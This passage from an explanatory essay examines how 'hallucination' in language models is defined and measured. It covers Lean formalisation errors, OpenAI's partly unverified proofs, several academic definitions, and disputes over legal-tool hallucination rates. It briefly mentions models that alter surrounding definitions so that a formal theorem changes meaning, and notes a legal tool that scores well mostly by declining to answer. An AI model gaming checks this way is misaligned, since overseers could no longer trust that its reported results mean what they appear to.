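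In the top three rows, which cover 252 cases (87% of the total), the source was accurate and clear, but the translation into Lean was wrong. One faulty definition was supposed to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The polynomial *x* + 3 has coefficients 1 and 3, but Lean also assigns a coefficient of 0 to *x*², *x*³ and every higher power. Because 0 is even, the definition excluded every polynomial, so any claim that began "for all polynomials with odd coefficients" would have been trivially true.

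The last row concerns the same problem 728 that counts as a success for AI. The problem's original wording was clearly not what Erdős intended, so the value of the proof also depended on choosing a sensible statement to prove.

An audit of a fixed set of 100 statements found 14 that did not faithfully represent the source, and *Formal Conjectures* treats this as a minimum. The audit is a better guide to the error rate than the 291 corrections, since nobody knows how many mismatches remain. Seven of the 14 had shifted slightly in meaning but were still reasonable problems of at least the same difficulty, and four were impossible to prove as written. Only three were weaker than intended, so a valid proof could have been counted as a solution without solving the intended problem.

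Errors in three statements out of 100 hardly affect a benchmark score, but they matter more to someone who relies on a single theorem and doesn't know whether it is one of the three. Experts in Lean and mathematics review every contribution to the collection, so the figure is also weak evidence about statements that a model translates without review. Half of the audited statements were solved research problems, and the rest were mostly simple tests and textbook results, which may be easier to translate than a new research question.

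To find mismatches, the collection's maintainers prove small test statements about each new definition. A test requiring an example of a polynomial with odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition. The maintainers also run automated provers on the open problems and examine any surprisingly easy proof or disproof. They use separate tools to detect models that change the surrounding definitions, because such changes can alter a theorem's meaning without altering its text. These checks make errors less likely, but a person still compares the formal statement with the source when a system solves an open problem.

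It also helps if other people write the statement before anyone has a proof, because they can't adapt it to the proof. When mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra, the statement was already in *Formal Conjectures*, and a Lean proof against it confirmed the result.

### OpenAI's checked and unchecked proofs

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes new results by an internal version of the company's Astra model, which formalised each argument in Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an evaluation in which an unreleased model attempted about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

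OpenAI acknowledged that the level of verification varied and that proofs without a formal check might contain errors, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that the company promised further formalisations as they became available.

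Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, which invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting some claims.

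Lean is good at catching a sign error that breaks an argument, because the faulty step no longer has the type that the next step requires. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious. He was mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, another mathematician, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been sensible, since a wrong proof in fluent mathematical prose looks much like a right one.

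Even a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The company took its formal statement from *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as notation, so it did not choose a convenient version of the question. But a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

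Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution, so the discrepancy is probably not fatal. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean checked one, while mathematicians have been trying to understand the other. The type check supports the claim that the problem has been solved, but not the steps printed in the paper.

### Facts the checker cannot see

A type can rule out every wrong answer if people can specify what makes an answer correct and the checker has all the information it needs to test for that. Sorting a list meets both conditions, as does proving a theorem whose formal statement matches the intended one. If correctness depends on a fact the checker cannot access, even the strongest type cannot rule out answers that get that fact wrong.

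The right type for the invoice is easy to describe as "the amount printed on this invoice", and only 412.50 belongs to it. But to apply the type, the checker needs the printed amount in a form it can compare. If the supplier sends the total as data, an ordinary program can copy it, and the company doesn't need a model. If the supplier sends a scan, other software has to read it first, and if that software misreads the total, the checker will compare the answer with the wrong amount. For a customer's mood, it isn't clear what the type should be.

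Formal proof doesn't remove this limit, because a proof can start from a false premise. A more sophisticated version of Air Canada's chatbot could write its invented rule for bereaved travellers as an axiom in Lean, add a traveller's dates and prove that the traveller qualifies for the discount. Every step would pass the type check. Lean can list the axioms that a proof relies on, so a careful reader could see that the conclusion depends on this rule, but they would have to look up the airline's policy to find out whether the rule exists.

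## Is every wrong answer a hallucination, and is every malformed one?

An invented airline rule and a misread total can both pass every type check. Both are wrong, but whether both are hallucinations depends on the definition. Researchers disagree about whether hedged answers, bad plans and true statements that the source doesn't support count as hallucinations.

### From translations to facts

The word "hallucination" came into research on text generation through machine translation. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a 2019 paper used it for translations unrelated to the source text. The 2019 researchers looked for changes to an input sentence that caused such translations.

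Researchers studying automatic summaries took up the idea. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people evaluate summaries by several neural systems and found substantial amounts of hallucinated content from every system. Summaries are judged against the input document, so a true statement can still be a hallucination. If the invoice doesn't mention when the supplier opened, a summary that adds the year 1998 contains a hallucination even if the year is correct. Maynez and colleagues call such additions extrinsic hallucinations. A total of 421.50 would be an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the invoice.

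Format played no part in this. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe the typical output of abstractive summarization systems as "fluent and wellformed" but unfaithful to the input. By "wellformed" they presumably meant good English rather than valid JSON, but they separated form from content as the invoice table does.

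Chatbots then began to answer questions without a source document, and many researchers switched to judging the answers against facts about the world. The two uses of "hallucination" can conflict. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model receives a passage that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on factual questions might not, because it is true.

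### Any departure from the correct output

The broadest definition comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume a ground-truth function *f* that returns the only correct output, *f*(*s*), for every input *s*. A model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong. With *h*<sub>*i*</sub> for the model after *i* training examples:

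for every *i* there is an input *s* such that *h*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

Strictly speaking, this describes a model rather than a single answer, but the test for each answer is simply whether it equals *f*(*s*). Xu and colleagues chose this definition because nobody has a formal account of meaning in the real world. With a function in place of truth, they could prove that no training method produces a model that is free of hallucination for every possible *f*. The core of the proof is short:

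1. List all the models under consideration, in all their stages of training, as *m*<sub>0</sub>, *m*<sub>1</sub>, *m*<sub>2</sub> and so on. List all possible inputs as *s*<sub>0</sub>, *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on.
2. For each number *k*, let *f*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>) be any output other than the one that *m*<sub>*k*</sub> gives for *s*<sub>*k*</sub>.
3. Every model on the list now disagrees with *f* on at least one input.

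This argument still holds when outputs are type-checked. Suppose every model on the list has to answer with one of the repair company's two ticket statuses, "open" or "closed". Let *f*(*s*<sub>*k*</sub>) be whichever status *m*<sub>*k*</sub> doesn't output. Every output is then well-typed, but every model still hallucinates. The argument works for any schema that accepts at least two values.

The theorem implies little about ordinary use, however, because *f* is constructed to contradict the models and need not resemble any question people ask. A model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs even if the probability of meeting one is tiny. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that this probability can be made as small as one likes with enough good training data and a suitable training method.

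Allowing only one correct output is also too strict for most tasks. If *f* returns "412.50", then both "412.5" and "I don't know" count as hallucinations. Suzuki and colleagues instead assign each input a set of acceptable outputs, *F*(*s*), and say that a model hallucinates on *s* if its output is outside the set. This is the same set as *C*(*x*) in the argument about fixed schemas. They call their definition "formal" rather than "semantic", meaning that it uses only set membership. The definition concerns format only if *F*(*s*) is restricted to certain formats.

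Under either version of the definition, practically every wrong answer is a hallucination. This makes the definition simple and independent of types, but gives no way to distinguish two swapped digits from an invented supplier.

### Plausible falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, a special case of errors. In their main example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, giving the day and month as numbers. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, but they had the requested format and a schema for dates would have accepted them.

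"Why Language Models Hallucinate" states that not all errors are hallucinations. One of its examples of an error is the greeting "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which is badly spelled but doesn't state anything false. Correct content in broken JSON is similar.

Their theory also gives a reason to expect the two kinds of error to behave differently. They compare writing a valid output with the apparently easier task of sorting outputs into valid and erroneous ones. Half of the examples to be sorted are valid and half are random errors. To use a language model as a sorter, they count an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where *E* is the set of possible errors. They then prove that

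error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ,

where *V* is the set of valid outputs and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. They argue that δ is small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so for people whose birthday is missing from the training data, the sorter can do little better than guess. Its error rate then approaches 1/2, and the lower limit on the writing error rate approaches 1. Spelling follows patterns that models learn well, so the sorting error rate and the lower limit on the writing error rate are both close to zero. The same should hold for a simple format such as a date, so a model can learn to write a date correctly even when it can't learn a particular person's birthday.

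Kalai and colleagues mention an alternative definition, under which a hallucination is an output with no basis in the training data or the prompt. *Innovation* (2026) explains how far this can depart from truth in an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, where a fact is anything that belongs to the collection of possible documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. It therefore hallucinates when it produces a true statement that no editor has added, but not when it copies a false one from an article.

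The main weakness of "plausible falsehood" as a definition is the word "plausible". A wrong total of 421.50 euros for office supplies is plausible, but 41 million euros is not, so the larger error might not count as a hallucination. One reason to treat it separately is that a careful reader would notice it. But if the schema sets no upper limit, the accounting program will accept both numbers, and there may be no reader to notice the error.

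### False claims about a stated world

Liu and colleagues try to cover the older definitions with a single one. Anyone who wants to count hallucinations must first specify:

- a reference world *W*, which determines what is true for the task;
- a view, meaning the part of *W* that the model can see;
- a conflict policy *P*, which settles what happens when sources disagree;
- a way to extract the set of claims *C*(*y*) that an output *y* expresses.

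A truth function *T*<sub>*W*,*P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) then labels each claim *c* about the input *x* as true, false or unknown. The output hallucinates if and only if

there is a claim *c* in *C*(*y*) with *T*<sub>*W*,*P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false.

For the invoice, *W* is what the invoice states, and the output 421.50 expresses the claim that the total is 421.50 euros. That claim is false, so the output is a hallucination under the formula, which does not test whether 421.50 is a number.

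In their example, a web agent (a model that acts on web pages) must find and click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The model says it will click the Submit button and tries to click an element called "submit-btn". The action implies that this element exists, but the page's code contains no such element.

If the model had described the page correctly and then clicked "Cancel", Liu and colleagues would call the mistake a planning error. "We do not call every wrong answer a hallucination", they write. They reserve the word for errors that reflect an incorrect belief about the reference world. The distinction matters for repairs because showing the page again might help a model that misread it, but not one that read it correctly and chose badly.

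The formula and this explanation do not always agree. In the ticket example, the model gave "on hold" a probability of 0.7, but the schema allowed only "open" and "closed". The resulting claim that the ticket is open is false, so the formula counts it. Yet as far as the probabilities show, the model didn't have an incorrect belief. Liu and colleagues also set aside cases where a model may know that it is uncertain but answers confidently because of its training. A birthday guessed this way is still a false claim, so the formula counts it too. The formula is easier to apply because it requires only the output and the reference, while nobody can reliably establish what a model believes.

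Whether a wrong answer is a hallucination also depends on which claims an evaluator extracts from it. One example is the tool call that used the program blastp where tblastn was needed. If the call implies only that blastp exists, it contains no false claim, and the mistake is a bad choice. Only an invented program name would then be a hallucination, which is close to how narrowly Willison uses the word for code. If the call also implies that blastp can make the required comparison, it is a hallucination. The function `largestDivisor` raises the same problem, because code states what it is supposed to do only if the evaluator reads its name as a claim. Liu and colleagues concede that how to extract claims is a design decision.

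They also overstate how well the formula covers the older definitions. Maynez and colleagues' definition includes statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Under the formula, these would normally be unknown, so they would not count as hallucinations. In one example, a model gives a population for the fictional country of Freedonia, and Liu and colleagues mark that claim as unknown. The framework allows an evaluator to recover the older definition, but only by adding a rule that anything missing from the source is false.

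The definition works best when software can compute the truth function exactly. For example, a chess program can check a model's claim that White can capture Black's queen in one move. This resembles a very strong type check, but the program needs the board position as well as the model's output.

### Confident wrong answers

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a confident wrong answer, and counts a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. If 421.50 is the wrong total, "The total is 421.50" is a hallucination, but "I'm not sure, maybe 421.50" is not.

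To find out how other researchers use the word, Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. This is looser than the definition Kim and colleagues propose, so the 35% may overstate support for their definition. They also surveyed a small sample of 24 first authors of such papers. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

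They give two reasons for replacing plausibility with confidence as a criterion. Current models are "fluent by default", so nearly every output sounds plausible and requiring plausibility excludes almost nothing. A confident error is also more dangerous than a hedged one, because the reader gets no cue to check it.

Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations by asking the same question in other ways, without adding hints. If some rephrasing, instruction or sampling setting yields the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a psychological experiment that asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. If no variant yields the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a "confabulation". The split is useful for choosing a remedy because, on average across seven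 uncertainty-based detection methods, about 30% of detected semantic illusions were then corrected, compared with 4% of detected confabulations. The tests used factual questions and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

The exact rules don't fully match the definition, however, because they label the question rather than the answer. If a model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers a rephrased version correctly, the rules label the case a semantic illusion and hence a hallucination. Conversely, a confident wrong answer to the original question doesn't count if the model never gets it right and expresses uncertainty in response to some variant. When Kim and colleagues added one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors labelled as confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, and the share labelled as uncertainty rose from 2%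 to 32%. These shares could change even if the model's answers to the original questions did not.

#### Does the same reasoning apply to types?

If fluency is a useless criterion for hallucination because nearly every output is fluent, well-typedness should be useless wherever software enforces a schema, because every finished output is well-typed. Counting only malformed outputs as hallucinations would then give a hallucination rate of zero however many answers were wrong, while requiring hallucinations to be well-typed would exclude nothing.

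Without enforcement, the criterion separates well-typed outputs from malformed ones, but this division may have little to do with correctness. When the prompt in Ray's main experiment only asked for JSON, about 19.5% of the well-typed outputs were right (12.0 / 61.5), compared with 20.0% of the malformed ones (7.7 / 38.5). These were very small models on short problems, and in other settings a model that gets the format wrong may also be more likely to get the content wrong.

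Kim and colleagues' second reason excludes hedged answers from being hallucinations, but it does not exclude malformed wrong ones. A malformed answer does give a cue, because the receiving program stops, but the cue concerns the JSON and not the content, which is what "I'm not sure" warns about. A developer who sees a missing brace will probably add it, and the program will then accept the wrong total without further warning.

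A schema can also determine whether an answer is confident, even though Kim and colleagues' definition of a confident wrong answer doesn't mention format. A model can't express uncertainty in a field that accepts only a number, so any wrong number there counts as confident under their definition. This can matter a great deal, as GPT-5.5's invented reactions in Usman's experiment showed.

### Is "hallucination" the wrong word?

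In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the term "hallucination" altogether. They argue that models which produce false claims are neither lying nor hallucinating, and prefer the word "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. They say models cannot have that concern and are designed to produce text that only looks as if it were written with it. They think the word matters because metaphors shape how policymakers and the public understand a technology.

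Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Hicks and colleagues apply Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to a system that is not an agent. The objection is reasonable, because being indifferent to the truth seems to require the ability to care about it. Hicks and colleagues might reply that indifference requires only a lack of concern for the truth, and that a program certainly lacks it.

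A more practical limitation of their term is that it doesn't separate wrong answers from right ones. If a model's output is bullshit because of how the model produces it, the right row of the invoice table, with its correct total of 412.50, is bullshit as much as the wrong one. People would still need a word for the wrong outputs.

Kim and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication" to "hallucination", and others favour "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory. Neither term fits an error such as two swapped digits very well. Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to replace "hallucination" now, and they are probably right. Researchers would also still have to decide which errors a new term covers.

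### Six outputs, five definitions

The table applies the main definitions to six outputs about the invoice for 412.50 euros. For the second column, assume that the one correct output is complete, valid JSON where the task calls for JSON, and that it contains nothing the task didn't ask for.

| Output | Unsupported by the source | Differs from the one correct output | Plausible falsehood | False claim about the reference world | Confident wrong answer |
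|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 421.50 as the total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "It may be 421.50, but I'm not sure" | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| "The supplier opened in 1998" (true, but not on the invoice) | Yes | Yes | No | Depends | No |
| A payment scheduled a day late, although the model reported the due date correctly | No | Yes | No | No | Depends |
| "Doubloons" in the currency field | Yes | Yes | Depends | Yes | Yes |
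| `{"total": 412.50` with the closing brace missing | No | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |

It is unclear whether Kalai and colleagues would call the hedged answer a hallucination, because they contrast guessing with admitting uncertainty, and this answer does both. Liu and colleagues exclude vague hedges from their framework but would include a testable one, such as "421.50 with a probability of 70%".

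The supplier's opening year is a false claim in Liu and colleagues' sense only if the evaluator treats the invoice as complete. The late payment is a confident wrong answer if a benchmark compares the model's plan with a correct one and marks it wrong. Kim and colleagues tested only factual questions, so they did not have to decide this case. "Doubloons" is false, but few people would find it plausible on a modern invoice.

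Only the number 421.50 falls under all five definitions, and it is the only one of the two wrong field values that passes the schema. The strongest claim about types, that typed output cannot hallucinate, therefore conflicts with every definition in the table. The definitions disagree about the other wrong outputs. Liu and colleagues sensibly exclude bad plans, since a payment scheduled a day late needs a different fix from a misread due date. Excluding hedged answers also makes sense if the purpose is to count errors that readers are likely to miss. Neither exclusion depends on whether the output is well-typed.

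### When the content is right and the format is wrong

The missing brace in the last row of the table is a hallucination under the strict ground-truth definition, which counts any difference from *f*(*s*). Under Suzuki and colleagues' version, it depends on which outputs the developer finds acceptable. The output is not a hallucination if the set *F*(*s*) contains every string from which a person could read the right total, but it is one if *F*(*s*) contains only strings that the accounting program can read.

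Malformed output could also count as a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, because their list of possible reference worlds includes a formal grammar. Suppose the reference is the grammar of JSON. If a model writes "This text is valid JSON" under a text with a missing brace, that sentence is a false claim about the reference and so a hallucination. But the text with the missing brace makes no claim about JSON. To count it as a hallucination, the evaluator has to treat every output as if it came with the claim that it is valid JSON. That goes further than the Submit-button example, in which the model explicitly named a button.

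Even if the evaluator accepts the implied claim, the grammar is only one possible reference. The invoice table shows how the verdict changes with it. Suppose the currency field allows EUR, USD and GBP, and the invoice is in euros:

| Value in the currency field | Judged against the list of allowed values | Judged against the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| "EUR" | Right | Right |
| "Euros" | Wrong | Right |
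| "USD" | Right | Wrong |
| "Doubloons" | Wrong | Wrong |

This explains the two uses of "hallucination" in OpenAI's developer guide. In the guide's promise about enum values, the reference is the list of allowed values, while in its warning about made-up content, the reference is the input. Both uses fit Liu and colleagues' formula, but a model can match one reference perfectly and still fail on the other.

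Some taxonomies include format failures more directly. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that seems credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context. One of its 11 categories of hallucination, "task requirement inconsistency", covers outputs that don't meet the requested format, length, subject or tone.

An answer can fall into this category even if it is true. Under the instructions for the people who checked the test data, the unmet requirement must be the only error, and the output should otherwise agree with the input and with general knowledge. The correct total in the wrong format therefore counts as a hallucination in *HAD* if the task specified a format. Another category, "structural incoherence", includes incomplete text and pointless repetition. According to the instructions, the information in such an output is not necessarily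 incorrect. An output that stops before the closing brace could fall under either category.

Task requirement inconsistency accounts for 102 of the 1,124 hallucinated examples in the test set and structural incoherence for 197, together about 27%. GPT-4o deliberately inserted the errors into correct outputs, so these numbers don't measure how common such failures are in practice. But a program can score well on part of this hallucination test by detecting repeated or unfinished text, without checking any facts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, by Cossio (2025), also lists departures from instructions and nonsensical responses as types of hallucination.

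*HAD* judges format against the user's instruction, so format matters only because an instruction can mention it, just as it can ask for a friendly tone or fewer than 50 words. The output "412.50 euros" is a hallucination if the instruction asks for a bare number, but correct if it asks for the amount with its currency. An invented supplier is a hallucination even if the instruction doesn't mention format.

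Counting failures to follow instructions as hallucinations is therefore consistent, but it extends the word well beyond false content. A 5% hallucination rate could mean that the model invented the total in 5% of its answers or that it left out a closing brace in 5% of them. A developer can fix the missing braces with constrained decoding, but has to check the totals against the invoices to find the invented ones.

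## How does the definition change a measured hallucination rate?

The hallucination rate for a single set of outputs can vary several-fold with the definition. Suppose a company uses a language model to extract the totals from 100 invoices, and an employee checks the results against the invoices. The output schema includes a comment field for expressing doubt or declining to answer.

At first the prompt only asks for the schema, and five outputs are malformed. The employee doesn't check their content. The company then switches on constrained decoding, and the five malformed outputs become three right answers and two confident wrong ones. All the numbers are invented:

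| Output | Schema requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 73 |
| Abstention | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong, stated confidently | 9 | 11 |
| Wrong, but hedged | 4 | 4 |
| True, but not supported by the invoice | 2 | 2 |
| Malformed, content not checked | 5 | 0 |

The definitions then give these hallucination rates:

| What counts as a hallucination | Schema requested | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
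| Malformed output | 5% | 0% |
| A confident wrong answer | 9% | 11% |
| Any answer known to be wrong | 13% | 15% |
| Anything the invoice does not support | 15% | 17% |
| Any difference from the one correct output | 30% | 27% |

Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as a false claim about the reference world. Under this definition, the measured rate before the change is 9% if the evaluator excludes all hedged answers and up to 13% otherwise.

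A developer who counts only malformed output could announce that constrained decoding has eliminated hallucinations, even though the number of known wrong answers has risen from 13 to 15. The hallucination count also falls under the strictest definition, because all five malformed outputs counted as hallucinations and three of them are now right.

The rise from 13 to 15 doesn't prove that the schema made the model worse. Two of the malformed outputs may already have contained wrong totals. Since nobody checked them, the true number of wrong answers before the change was anywhere from 13 to 18. The schema certainly changed what reaches the accounting program, which used to reject all five malformed outputs and now records three more right totals and two more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong payment costs.

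### "Hallucination-free" legal citations

A dispute over legal research tools shows how much the definition can matter. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market for legal databases. In late 2023 and early 2024, they introduced tools that answer legal questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

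In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these promises with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the evaluation, so they could not afterward select those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 were about law that differs between courts or has changed. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The researchers pasted each question into the tools by hand and scored every answer themselves.

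An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information. If it was correct, the researchers also checked its sources:

- **Grounded:** The answer cites valid sources for its key claims.
- **Ungrounded:** The answer doesn't cite sources for its key claims.
- **Misgrounded:** The answer cites a source that doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply.

Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or ungrounded. An answer that says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona* as support, because that case is about police questioning. To test the scoring rules, another person who had seen only the written instructions rescored 48 answers and agreed with the original label for 85.4% of them.

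The last column of this table is calculated from the rounded percentages in the others:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a database, but their ranking depends on how incomplete answers are counted. Ask Practical Law AI ties with Lexis+ AI for the lowest rate if incomplete answers count as harmless, but has the highest rate if they are excluded. It rarely hallucinated mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer.

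#### Was the definition too broad?

LexisNexis's promise was narrower than it sounds. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext, a legal technology site, that a "linked" citation is one the user can open and check. A missing link means the company could not validate the citation. He said the researchers had "taken a wider position on what constitutes a hallucination" and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. LexisNexis still used the study in its marketing, where *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) advertises that its tool was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product.

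If "hallucination-free" only means that the linked document exists, the claim may well be true, but Magesh and colleagues show that it then guarantees little. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and the tool named *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. This definition works like a schema check against a list of existing cases, so a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also count as free of hallucinations.

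Thomson Reuters had a different complaint, which was that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The first version of the study covered only one of the company's tools, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and articles rather than case law. The researchers had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool without success. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the company granted access after the study came out, and that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as either of the others.

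The company then said its internal tests showed an accuracy of about 90% "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). This is hard to compare with the study's 42%, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They also didn't count incomplete answers as accurate, but counting all of Westlaw's incomplete answers as accurate would have raised the figure to only 67%. The rest of the gap must come from the questions or the scoring, and outsiders can't check either without the company's data.

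Two months later, Dahn (2024), the head of Westlaw's product management, argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that companies should speak of "errors" rather than "hallucinations", because "hallucination" often means only fabrication. He writes that customers worry at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. His point weakens the complaint that the study's definition was too broad, because that definition covers the errors customers care about.

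Dahn and the researchers still disagree about which errors do the most harm. Dahn considers a wrong reference in an otherwise correct answer fairly harmless, since a lawyer who reads the source will notice it. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than an invented case because they are harder to spot. They are probably right that these errors are harder to spot, since a quick search exposes an invented case, but someone has to read a real case to see that it was misused. Dahn assumes that lawyers read every source. He says they would have to check every answer even if the error rate were 1%.

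LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* mentions a lawyer who defended a faulty filing by quoting LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations and was fined $3,500. LexisNexis has since changed the title of the blog post that made the promise, which now offers "trustworthy" citations, but the web address still contains the old wording.

The 17–33% hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues reported include false statements about the law and citations of real cases that don't support the claim. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) instead says that they found "fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses". Anyone who relied on this summary would expect up to a third of the answers to cite cases that don't exist.

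#### Newer evidence

Magesh and colleagues ran their tests between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April. LLRX calls the results outdated and calls it foolish to cite them against vendors in 2026. The rates shouldn't be read as estimates for current products, but the comparison of definitions doesn't depend on how current products perform.

The most comparable newer test is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), in which evaluators scored answers to about 200 American legal research questions collected in July 2025. Three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, averaged 80% for accuracy, as did ChatGPT, counting only the questions each tool was able to respond to. The evaluators scored source quality separately, and the legal tools averaged six points higher than ChatGPT on that measure.

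The remaining 20% is not a hallucination rate, because the evaluators gave partial credit and could mark down an answer for omissions. The test also doesn't settle the earlier dispute, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are missing. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

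In April 2026, a federal appeals court considered a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer tool. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the decision, *U.S. v. Farris*. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court used "hallucinations" only for fictitious cases, so by its usage the brief contained none. It held that the absence of fictitious cases did not excuse the lawyer.

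*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a definition that would cover such a brief. The test is whether the cited authority supports each important claim for the right court, date and stage of the proceedings. This is stricter than checking that a case exists and takes much more work.

### A percentage of what?

Two evaluators who agree on what a hallucination is can still report different rates, because they divide by different totals. With the schema enforced, the model in the invoice example gives 15 wrong answers:

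| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Questions the model answered | 15 / 90 | 17% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 15 / 25 | 60% |

The last calculation counts the two true but unsupported answers as correct. It resembles the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual knowledge that the company Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one.

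This is a sensible way to find out whether a model admits ignorance, but a poor measure of how often a user will get a wrong answer. Suppose the model learned to read eight of the ten invoices for which it had declined to give a total. It would have improved, and would still give only 15 wrong answers, but its measured hallucination rate would rise from 60% to 15 / 17, or 88%.

Longer answers raise a separate problem. Magesh and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it contains at least one error, and Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If a response makes *n* claims and each is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is

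1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

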